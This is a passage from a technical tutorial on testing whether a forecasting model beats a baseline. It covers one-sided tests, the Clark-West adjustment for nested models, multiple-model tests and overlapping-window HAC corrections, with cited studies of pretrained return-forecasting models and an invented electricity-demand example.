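so the null hypothesis covers every case in which the model is no better than the baseline. The statistic is the same, but only a large positive value counts as evidence. At the 5% level, the normal critical value is 1.645 instead of 1.96. The false-positive rate is 5% if the methods are equally accurate and lower if the model is worse.

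A one-sided test makes sense when the only decision is whether to replace the baseline. The forecaster will keep the baseline whether the model is equally accurate or much worse, so the test doesn't need to distinguish these cases. This gives it more power than a two-sided test. If the model's true advantage is 2.5 standard errors, the one-sided test detects it 80% of the time and the two-sided test 71%. To reach 80% power, the one-sided test needs about 21% fewer windows.

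The critical value 1.645 applies when the test statistic is normally distributed. A fixed-b test needs its own one-sided critical value, which is 2.00 for 75 windows and M = 12. With 1.645, that test would reject a true null hypothesis about 8% of the time.

One-sided tests are also more sensitive than two-sided tests to skewed loss differences. In the earlier example, a model with no expected advantage usually wins by 0.1 but loses by 0.9 one time in ten. With 40 independent windows, a one-sided t-test at the 5% level favours the model 8% of the time, because some samples contain at most one big loss. A one-sided test in the other direction favours the baseline only 1.6% of the time. In a two-sided test, the extra rejections in one direction are partly offset by the shortfall in the other.

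### What a one-sided test leaves out

A statistic of −3 is strong evidence that the model is worse than the baseline, but in a one-sided test it is "not significant", just like a statistic of 0.1. That evidence matters to anyone who already uses the model or may try it elsewhere.

*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of stock-return forecasts, shows how much a one-sided test can miss. It examines whether pretrained forecasting models look better in historical tests when their training data include the period being forecast. The models come in yearly versions, each trained on financial data up to the end of a given year. For US returns from 2001 onwards, the study compares the 2023 version, which had trained on nearly the whole test period, with the version that would have been current at the time. A one-sided test for improvement would have been a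 natural choice, because the worry is that future data inflate accuracy.

The 2023 version was less accurate in 17 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon, and six of these losses were significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. One of the three improvements had a two-sided p-value of 0.078. A one-sided test for improvement would have halved this to 0.039, resulting in one significant improvement and no significant losses.

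The direction must also be fixed in advance. A forecaster who looks at the sign of $\bar d$ and then runs a one-sided 5% test in that direction rejects whenever the statistic is above 1.645 or below −1.645. If the methods are equally accurate, this happens 10% of the time. Readers usually cannot tell when the direction was chosen, so a one-sided p-value is more convincing if a dated plan names the direction. Without such a plan, the two-sided p-value is safer to report.

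### When the model contains the baseline

The one-sided alternative is most natural when the baseline is a special case of the model. For example, a model might add an interest-rate term to a baseline that forecasts the historical average. Setting the term's coefficient to zero turns the model into the baseline, so econometricians say the model nests the baseline. With the true coefficients, the extra term cannot increase the expected squared error. *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011) traces the proposal to use one-sided tests in this case to a 1980 paper by Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee.

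But nesting causes a problem for Kenneth West's 1996 correction for parameter error, mentioned earlier. West asked which method would forecast better if the forecaster knew the true values of the parameters. The variance of $\sqrt n\,\bar d$ approaches

$$\Omega = V + \lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 E .$$

V is the long-run variance of the loss differences when the parameters are known, E is the contribution of errors in the parameter estimates, and C comes from the covariance between the loss differences and those errors. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the training scheme and on the ratio of forecasts to training observations. With an expanding training window, they are 0.31 and 0.61 if there are as many training observations as forecasts, and 0.05 and 0.09 if there are ten times as many.

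In two common cases, parameter error does not matter in large samples, and the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic is enough. This happens when the test period is short relative to the training period, or when the forecaster fits both models by least squares and compares their squared errors. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize squared error, so a small mistake in them has almost no effect on the expected loss, and C and E are both zero.

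West's theory requires Ω to be positive. If the model nests the baseline and the extra terms are useless, the two methods make identical forecasts at the true parameter values, so every loss difference is zero and so is Ω. The statistic can still be computed, because the estimated coefficients on the extra terms are not exactly zero, but it no longer follows a normal distribution.

It also tends to be negative. Suppose the target is pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the baseline always forecasts zero, and the model estimates p useless coefficients from R observations. The model's forecasts are then noise with a variance of about $p\sigma^2/R$, which is added to its expected squared error:

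$$E(d) \approx -\frac{p\sigma^2}{R}.$$

With four coefficients and 100 training observations, the model's squared error is about 4% higher on average. Over 100 one-step forecasts, the average loss difference has a standard error of about $0.04\sigma^2$, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic averages about −1. The statistic exceeds 1.645 less than 1% of the time, so the test is conservative and will often miss useful extra terms.

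### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, published as a journal article in 2007, remove this penalty. Let $f_b$ and $f_m$ be the forecasts of the baseline and the model, $e_b$ the baseline's error, and $\delta = f_m - f_b$ the amount by which the model departs from the baseline. The model's error is $e_b - \delta$, so the difference in squared errors is

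$$d = e_b^2-(e_b-\delta)^2 = 2e_b\delta-\delta^2 .$$

The first term is positive when the model departs from the baseline in the direction of the outcome. If the extra terms are useless and the baseline has no estimated parameters, this term has an expected value of zero, because nothing known at the forecast date predicts the baseline's error. The second term, $-\delta^2$, is never positive and accounts for the whole expected disadvantage. Clark and West add it back:

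$$d^{CW} = d+\delta^2 = 2e_b\delta .$$

The forecaster then tests the average of $d^{CW}$ in the same way as the average of d, using a HAC standard error if the forecasts overlap. She rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because useful extra terms make the expected value of $e_b\delta$ positive.

According to Clark and McCracken, the normal distribution is correct in large samples if the model uses a fixed-length training window and the baseline has no estimated parameters, as with a forecast of no change. If the baseline does have estimated parameters, the normal distribution is only an approximation, and Clark and West expect the false-positive rate to be slightly below the nominal level. Clark and McCracken also describe exact large-sample critical values and bootstrap methods for nested models, but these take more work.

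### Predictive content and forecast accuracy

The Clark-West adjustment changes the null hypothesis to one in which the extra terms have no predictive content in the population. Rejecting this null is evidence that $E(e_b\delta)$ is above zero, but the model forecasts better only if $2E(e_b\delta)$ exceeds $E(\delta^2)$, which the test does not check.

Suppose, for example, that the target is $0.05x$ plus noise, where x is a predictor and both x and the noise have variance 1. The baseline forecasts zero, and the model estimates the coefficient on x from 100 observations. The predictor is useful, and $2E(e_b\delta)$ is $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$. But $E(\delta^2)$ is $0.05^2 + 1/100 = 0.0125$, so the expected loss difference is −0.0075 and the model forecasts worse than the baseline. It would need more than 400 training observations to forecast better. With enough test windows, the Clark-West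 test would almost certainly reject, but the forecaster would be wrong to adopt the model estimated from 100 observations.

A rejection suggests that part of the model's departure from the baseline is worth using. If the forecaster adds a fraction k of δ to the baseline forecast, the expected gain is $2kE(e_b\delta) - k^2E(\delta^2)$, which is positive for small enough k whenever $E(e_b\delta)$ is positive. In the example, any k between 0 and 0.4 improves on the baseline, and 0.2 is best, though the gain is tiny.

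Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the accuracy of forecasts as the forecaster makes them, including the effect of errors in the estimated coefficients. They compare whole forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, a way of estimating it and a training window length. They point out that West's test tends to choose a large, correctly specified model over a small, misspecified one, even when the small one forecasts better because its parameters are easier to estimate.

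Their theory holds the length of the training window fixed while the number of forecasts grows. The estimated coefficients therefore do not converge, the loss differences do not shrink to zero, and the normal distribution applies even to nested models. In its simplest form, the test is the Diebold-Mariano test with a different justification. The theory does not cover an expanding training window, because estimation error then shrinks over time. Clark and McCracken add that there is little simulation evidence on how many forecasts the test needs relative to the length of the training window.

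Giacomini and White's main proposal goes further by testing whether anything known at the forecast date, such as the latest loss difference or an indicator of recession, predicts which method will do better next. The null hypothesis that nothing does is very restrictive. Zhu and Timmermann prove in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that with squared errors it holds only if the expected outcome always lies exactly halfway between the two forecasts. This is rarely possible when the forecasts contain estimation errors. The criticism does not apply to the hypothesis that the methods are equally accurate on average.

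For deciding whether to replace a baseline, the right hypothesis is therefore about the methods as estimated, and the right quantity to test is the unadjusted loss difference. The Clark-West test suits a researcher who wants to know whether, for example, interest rates contain any information about future stock returns.

### Both tests in one study

Chen and colleagues report both kinds of result. Before studying the effect of future training data, they checked whether the versions that were current at the time could beat a forecast equal to the historical average. They forecast average monthly returns over the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and reported the reduction in squared error and a one-sided Clark-West p-value. Some of their results follow. The international figures are averages over 13 markets, including New Zealand.

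| Market | Model | Months ahead | Reduction in squared error | Clark-West p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chronos Tiny | 6 | 15.12% | 0.002 |
| United States | Chronos Mini | 12 | 9.95% | 0.078 |
| United States | TimesFM 20M | 3 | 1.38% | 0.020 |
| International | TimesFM 8M | 6 | −0.71% | 0.011 |
| International | TimesFM 20M | 3 | −10.01% | 0.018 |
| New Zealand | TimesFM 20M | 3 | −24.35% | 0.020 |

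In New Zealand, TimesFM 20M had a squared error 24% higher than the historical average's, yet its Clark-West test was significant. Its forecasts departed from the average in a useful direction but much too far. Someone comparing only p-values would prefer these forecasts to Chronos Mini's US forecasts, which reduced squared error by almost 10%. Chen and colleagues call the Clark-West result a diagnostic, which fits because these pretrained models do not literally contain the historical average as a special case.

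Their charts show a 95% HAC interval for the raw reduction next to a 90% interval for the adjusted one. They use 90% for the adjusted reduction because that interval lies entirely above zero exactly when the one-sided test rejects at the 5% level. The lower confidence level also makes the interval 16% shorter than a 95% interval would be, and this difference in length does not indicate greater precision.

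The HAC estimates use Bartlett weights with only h − 1 lags, so they have the shortfall described earlier. If the correlations are triangular, correcting the shortfall would raise the p-value for Chronos Tiny's 12-month US forecasts from 0.040 to about 0.08.

To explain why future training data did not help, Chen and colleagues use the same algebra as the Clark-West adjustment. They take the current version as the baseline and treat δ as the revision caused by switching to another version. Two quantities decide whether the revision reduces the squared error:

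$$\kappa = \frac{E(e_b\delta)}{\sqrt{E(e_b^2)\,E(\delta^2)}}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{E(\delta^2)}{E(e_b^2)}} .$$

κ measures how well the revisions line up with the baseline's errors, and r measures their size. The revision helps only if κ exceeds r/2, whereas predictive content in the Clark-West sense requires only that κ is positive. For US forecasts from versions trained on later data, κ averaged −0.014 and r/2 averaged 0.137, so the revisions were large but unrelated to the errors. Switching to a version one year older gave an average κ of 0.136 and an average r/2 of 0.133. Those revisions contained useful information, but their size cancelled almost all of the benefit.

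### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

Diebold's objection to using the test to compare models rather than forecasts applies to much of this literature. West, Clark and McCracken use similar statistics to determine which model is true, or at least which is the better approximation. Diebold argues that splitting the data is a poor way to do that, because fitting a model on one part and evaluating it on the other gives up information. The classical F-test on the full sample is the most powerful test for comparing two nested linear models with normal errors. Bayesian comparisons and the usual information criteria also use all the data.

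In *Comment*, a reply published alongside the journal version of Diebold's paper, Hansen and Timmermann agree that such tests have low power to show that a coefficient differs from zero. They argue, however, that the tests make it harder to get a false result by trying many models, because a useless model starts with a handicap in new data. If a researcher fits k useless predictors by least squares, the sum of squared errors, in units of the noise variance, falls by k on average in the fitted data but rises by k on average in new data.

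In a simulation, a researcher tried every model with exactly four predictors from a pool of useless ones. The researcher succeeded if the best of these models beat the true model by a margin that a single model reaches 5% of the time in the fitted data. With a pool of 25 predictors, the researcher succeeded more than 70% of the time in the fitted data. In new data, the researcher needed a pool of 20 predictors, or 4,845 models, to succeed even 5% of the time.

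This protection comes from the same handicap that the Clark-West adjustment removes. Hansen and Timmermann accept that their argument is weaker for adjusted tests. It is also weaker when the researcher can choose where to split the data, since trying several split dates can more than quadruple a 5% rejection rate. The argument also depends on the baseline having fewer parameters to estimate. If a forecaster tries many methods that are as accurate as the baseline, none has this handicap, and false positives accumulate quickly.

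Diebold's argument is convincing for a researcher who wants to know whether a coefficient is zero. It has little bearing on choosing between a baseline and a model for future use, where accuracy on new data matters most. Diebold accepts that such tests can be useful for learning how methods performed in the past.

### Testing the best of many models

Forecasters often try several models and test the one with the lowest loss. If ten independent models are all exactly as accurate as the baseline, the chance that at least one passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With 60 models it is about 95%. Dividing the significance level by the number of models controls this risk, but it loses power when the models make similar forecasts, because their test results are then correlated.

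Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the one-sided null hypothesis that even the best of m models is no better than the baseline:

$$H_0: \max_{k=1,\dots,m} E(d_k) \le 0 .$$

The test statistic is the largest of the m average loss differences, multiplied by √n. To find its critical value, the forecaster resamples blocks of windows, using the same windows for every model to preserve the correlations between models. In each resample, the forecaster subtracts each model's original average from its new one and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima, also multiplied by √n, is the critical value.

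White's test can lose power when the list includes bad models. Subtracting the original averages treats every model as exactly as good as the baseline, so a model that is much worse but has erratic losses can produce large maxima and raise the critical value for all the others. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability divides each average by its standard error and no longer treats a model as equal to the baseline if its average is too far below zero. With 333 observations, the cutoff is about 1.9 standard errors below zero.

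In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) applied Hansen's test to five pretrained models. The models forecast the returns of Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures 5 to 120 minutes ahead, using four versions of the input data, such as raw prices and volatility-adjusted returns. The baseline was a forecast of no change. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before scoring the main test data, which covered 333 trading days for one market and 316 for the other. Under the plan, a model counted as better only if its mean absolute error was at least 0.5% lower than the baseline's and the 95% interval excluded equality.

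None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market met this standard. Hansen's test covered 60 combinations in each market and gave a p-value of 1.000 in both, because every model had a higher average loss than the baseline. Hansen's statistic is set to zero when no model has a lower average loss than the baseline, and no resampled maximum can be lower than zero, so the p-value is 1.

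All 160 models had 95% intervals entirely on the side of higher error, and their errors ranged from 0.7% above the baseline's to 139 times as large. A reader who saw only the p-value could think the models were about as good as the baseline. The one-sided test only checks whether any model is worth adopting, so the separate intervals are needed to show that all of them were worse.

Upadhyay also checked how small an advantage the study could have detected, using simulated one-minute returns that tended to have the same sign as the one before. When the sign repeated less than about 60% of the time, even a forecaster who knew the pattern rarely passed the detection test with 2,000 forecasts. The study therefore cannot rule out small advantages.

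Upadhyay describes the study as preregistered, but kept the plan on a local computer with a time stamp and a digital fingerprint instead of filing it with an independent registry. Upadhyay also discloses that earlier versions of the plan no longer exist and that summary statistics of the returns were visible before the plan was final. This is weaker than public registration, but the plan still documents the direction of the tests and the list of models.

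The plan affected how one result was reported. It included a one-sided test of whether another model, Kronos-small, could rank the next day's Nasdaq returns, and it also required trading on the forecasts to be profitable enough. In the main test data the ranking was significant (p = 0.015), but the trading profit was too small. In a later sample the Nasdaq ranking was no longer significant (p = 0.53), while the S&P 500 forecasts met both conditions, with a p-value of 0.004 for the ranking. Without a plan, a forecaster could have published the S&P 500 result alone. Upadhyay reported it but did not claim it as a success, because it was one of four results examined and came from the secondary market after the primary test had failed twice.

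## A worked example with sixty overlapping windows

The data in this example are invented. An analyst compares a model of monthly electricity demand with a seasonal naive baseline. Every three months, both methods forecast the next 12 months, and the loss is the average absolute error over those months as a percentage of demand. There are n = 60 test windows with L = 12 and S = 3, so q = 4 and $K_0$ = 3. The windows cover 59 × 3 + 12 = 189 months, enough for only 15 windows that don't overlap.

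The baseline's average loss is 3.00% and the model's is 2.82%, so $\bar d$ is 0.18 percentage points. The loss differences have a variance of 0.16. Their autocorrelations are 0.70, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 at lags 1 to 5, and zero at lags 6 to 10. Before computing any losses, the analyst chose a one-sided test of whether the model beats the baseline, at the 5% level, and a bandwidth of 1.3√n.

Overlap alone would give correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at lags 1, 2 and 3, and zero after that. The values at lags 4 and 5 do not show that the dependence extends beyond the overlap, because the standard error of an autocorrelation at these lags is about 0.20.

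### Testing the average difference

If the windows were independent, the standard error would be $0.40/\sqrt{60} = 0.0516$ and the t-statistic would be 0.18/0.0516 = 3.49. The one-sided critical value with 59 degrees of freedom is 1.67, so the model's advantage would look highly significant. Starting a new window every month would yield 178 windows from the same record. With the same mean and variance, the t-statistic would rise to 6.0.

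The corrected tests replace the variance of 0.16 with an estimate of the long-run variance. With equal weights on the three lags at which windows overlap,

$$\hat V_{eq} = 0.16\,[1+2(0.70+0.45+0.20)] = 0.16 \times 3.70 = 0.592 .$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.592/60} = 0.0993$, and the statistic falls to 1.81. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold factor, which is 0.942 for 60 windows and q = 4, lowers the statistic to 1.71, still just above the critical value of 1.67.

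With Bartlett weights and the same three lags, the estimate is smaller:

$$\hat V = 0.16\,[1+2(0.75\times0.70+0.50\times0.45+0.25\times0.20)] = 0.16\times2.60 = 0.416 .$$

The statistic is then 2.16. A forecaster who switched from equal weights to Newey-West weights only to avoid negative variance estimates would get a noticeably stronger result from the same data.

The analyst's chosen rule gives $1.3\sqrt{60} = 10.07$, which rounds up to M = 11. The weights on the first five lags are now 10/11, 9/11, 8/11, 7/11 and 6/11, and the variance is 3.48 times the ordinary variance. The standard error is 0.0964 and the statistic is 1.87. This exceeds the normal critical value of 1.645, but the fixed-b critical value, with b = 11/60 = 0.183, is

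$$c_{0.95} = 1.6449+0.4007+0.0106-0.0021 = 2.05 .$$

The planned test therefore does not reject the null hypothesis. The p-value is about 0.06, and an average difference of 0.20 would have been significant.

Using fixed-b critical values without widening the bandwidth would not have prevented the rejection. At M = 4, b is only 0.067 and the one-sided critical value is 1.79, well below the statistic of 2.16. The unrounded statistic, 2.162, even slightly exceeds the two-sided critical value of 2.160.

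### Testing the win count

The model wins 40 of the 60 windows. If the windows were independent, the one-sided binomial p-value would be about 0.007. The normal approximation gives $z = (40-30)/\sqrt{15} = 2.58$.

To correct for overlap, the analyst can convert the correlations of the loss differences into correlations of wins. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) and *Number of Sign Changes* (2019) both give the probability that two correlated normal variables with mean zero are both positive, from which the arcsine formula used earlier follows. The five correlations become 0.49, 0.30, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03, and the variance factor is

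$$1+2(0.494+0.297+0.128+0.064+0.032) = 3.03 .$$

Dividing 2.58 by √3.03 gives z = 1.48 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.07.

This calculation takes the correlations as known. An analyst with the full sequence of wins and losses would instead apply the Newey-West estimator to it directly. If the sequence had exactly the correlations above, the statistic with M = 11 would be 1.67, again below the fixed-b critical value of 2.05. This statistic is larger than 1.48 because the Bartlett weights shrink the correlations and the estimator uses the observed variance of the indicators, 2/9, instead of the 1/4 that holds under the null hypothesis.

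A simpler check is to count how often the winner changes from one window to the next. *Number of Sign Changes* quotes Rice's 1945 result that a normal series with mean zero and lag-1 correlation ρ is expected to change sign $(n-1)\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ times. With ρ = 0.70 and 60 windows, this is about 15, compared with 29.5 for independent windows. If a report gives a binomial p-value and its plot shows only about 15 changes, the p-value is not trustworthy.

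The test that Diebold and Lopez describe splits the windows into four interleaved sets of 15 and tests each at the 1.25% level. The one-sided p-value is 0.018 for 12 wins in 15 and 0.004 for 13, so the test rejects only if at least one set contains 13 or more wins. If the sets contain 11, 10, 10 and 9 wins, the smallest p-value is 0.059 and the test does not reject. It had little chance of rejecting, because even if the model's true win rate were two thirds, a given set would reach 13 wins only 8% of the time.

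### The results together

The variance factor in this table is the estimated variance divided by the variance under independence. All critical values are for one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Test | Variance factor | Statistic | Critical value | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, independence | 1.00 | 3.49 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Average, equal weights, 3 lags | 3.70 | 1.81 | 1.645 | Yes |
| The same with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold factor | 3.70 | 1.71 | 1.67 | Yes |
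| Average, Bartlett, M = 4, normal | 2.60 | 2.16 | 1.645 | Yes |
| Average, Bartlett, M = 4, fixed-b | 2.60 | 2.16 | 1.79 | Yes |
| Average, Bartlett, M = 11, normal | 3.48 | 1.87 | 1.645 | Yes |
| Average, Bartlett, M = 11, fixed-b | 3.48 | 1.87 | 2.05 | No |
| Wins, independence | 1.00 | 2.58 | 1.645 | Yes |
| Wins, arcsine correction | 3.03 | 1.48 | 1.645 | No |
| Wins, four interleaved sets | | 11 wins | 13 wins | No |

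### Where the differences come from

The statistics for the average differ mostly because the variance estimates are biased. If the sample autocorrelations are the true ones, the correct variance factor is 1 + 2(1.50) = 4.00 and the correct statistic is 1.74. Assuming independence leaves out three quarters of the variance and doubles the statistic. Bartlett weights with M = 4 give a variance factor of only 2.60, because they shrink the correlations at lags 1 to 3 and omit those at lags 4 and 5.

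Widening the bandwidth to 11 raises the factor by 0.88. Giving more weight to lags 1 to 3 accounts for 0.70 of this, and including lags 4 and 5 accounts for the other 0.18. The result does not depend on whether the small correlations at lags 4 and 5 are real, because without them the statistic would be 1.92, still below 2.05.

The two rows for M = 11 have the same statistic, but the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.05 to allow for errors in the variance estimate. Roughly half of the increase allows for noise in the estimate, and the rest allows for the bias from using deviations from $\bar d$.

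The larger bandwidth and the fixed-b critical value together reduce false rejections more than either does alone. In a rough calculation that again takes the sample autocorrelations as true, the test with M = 4 rejects a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time with the normal critical value and 9% with the fixed-b one. With M = 11, the rates are about 10% and 6%.

The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold result is harder to dismiss. In the simulations in *ForeComp*, with 75 forecasts three steps ahead, that test rejected a true null hypothesis 4.8% of the time in one design and 5.4% in the other, about as accurate as the fixed-b test. But the series in the first design had autocorrelations of only 0.48 and 0.19 at the first two lags and zero after that, much weaker than in this example. Here the variance estimate from three autocovariances is about as noisy as an ordinary variance estimate with 10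 degrees of freedom. The statistic of 1.71 exceeds the critical value of 1.67 for 59 degrees of freedom, but would fall short of the 1.81 required with 10.

The win-count rows test a different null hypothesis, but their test statistic also falls, from 2.58 to 1.48, because of the correction for bias in the variance estimate. The corrected p-value is 0.07, close to the 0.06 for the average loss difference. If the loss differences are normal with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.40, the model should win 67% of windows, or 40.4 out of 60. The observed 40 wins therefore show no sign of asymmetry and add almost no evidence beyond the average, and the choice of null hypothesis makes little difference here.

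### How the result depends on the bandwidth

Repeating the test at several bandwidths, each with its own fixed-b critical value, shows how close the result is:

| M | Statistic | Critical value | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.16 | 1.79 | Yes |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.87 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.92 | 1.94 | No |
| 11 | 1.87 | 2.05 | No |

The test rejects at every bandwidth from 1 to 7 and at none from 8 to 11. *ForeComp* calls a conclusion fragile when it changes like this. It recommends favouring the fixed-smoothing result when the standard tests give a different one, but here two reasonable fixed-smoothing tests give different results. Coroneo and Iacone's rule, √n rounded down, gives M = 7 and a significant result, while the rule of Lazarus and colleagues gives M = 11 and an insignificant one. An analyst who had not chosen a rule in advance could therefore report whichever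 result was more convenient.

More data would help more than a different rule. If the next ten windows had the same mean, variance and autocorrelations, M would still be 11, the statistic would rise to 2.02 and the critical value would fall to 1.99. Collecting them would take another two and a half years, and the analyst would have to plan the second test in advance.

### What to publish

The interval for the average difference should use the same standard error and bandwidth as the test. Lazarus and colleagues recommend multiplying the standard error by the fixed-b critical value. The two-sided value for M = 11 is 2.52, so the 95% interval is 0.18 ± 2.52 × 0.0964, or −0.06 to 0.42. Assuming independence would give an interval of 0.08 to 0.28, less than half as wide. The 90% interval, which matches the one-sided test, is −0.02 to 0.38.

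A short report on this comparison could read as follows:

The comparison uses 60 test windows of 12 months, starting every 3 months and covering 189 months. Successive windows overlap by 75% (q = 4), and windows up to $K_0$ = 3 steps apart share months. The model's mean absolute percentage error averages 2.82%, against 3.00% for the baseline, an advantage of 0.18 percentage points (95% interval −0.06 to 0.42). The standard error is a Newey-West estimate with M = 11 (10 lags), from the rule 1.3√n. A plan written before scoring set the test's direction, level and bandwidth rule. The statistic is 1.87 and the one-sided 5% fixed-b critical value is 2.05, so the advantage is not significant. This result depends on the bandwidth. With fixed-b critical values, the test rejects for M = 1 to 7 but not for M = 8 to 11. The model won 40 of 60 windows (67%), with no ties, and the one-sided p-value for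 this win count, corrected for overlap, is 0.07.

The report gives both M and the number of lags so that readers don't confuse them, and it includes enough information to redo the test with another critical value. It does not call the methods equally accurate, because the interval includes a small disadvantage and an advantage of 0.42 points, which would reduce the baseline's error by 14%. A plot of the 60 loss differences should accompany the text, and a supplementary file should contain the two loss series.

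With real data, the version of the outcome data can decide whether a result is significant, as the replications in *ForeComp* illustrate. In a comparison Stark published in 2010, a survey's forecasts of US output growth in the current quarter had an error 19% lower than a statistical model's (p = 0.020) when measured against the first official estimate. When measured against the figures published one quarter later, the survey's error was 12% lower (p = 0.070).

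The treatment of missing forecasts also affects the test. To reproduce Coroneo and Iacone's results, *ForeComp* sets missing forecast errors to zero. If only one method's error is missing, the zero gives that method a perfect score for the quarter. Dropping the quarter avoids this but shifts the lags in the variance estimate, as dropping ties does. If only a few forecasts are missing, the analyst can run the test both ways and report whether the conclusion changes.
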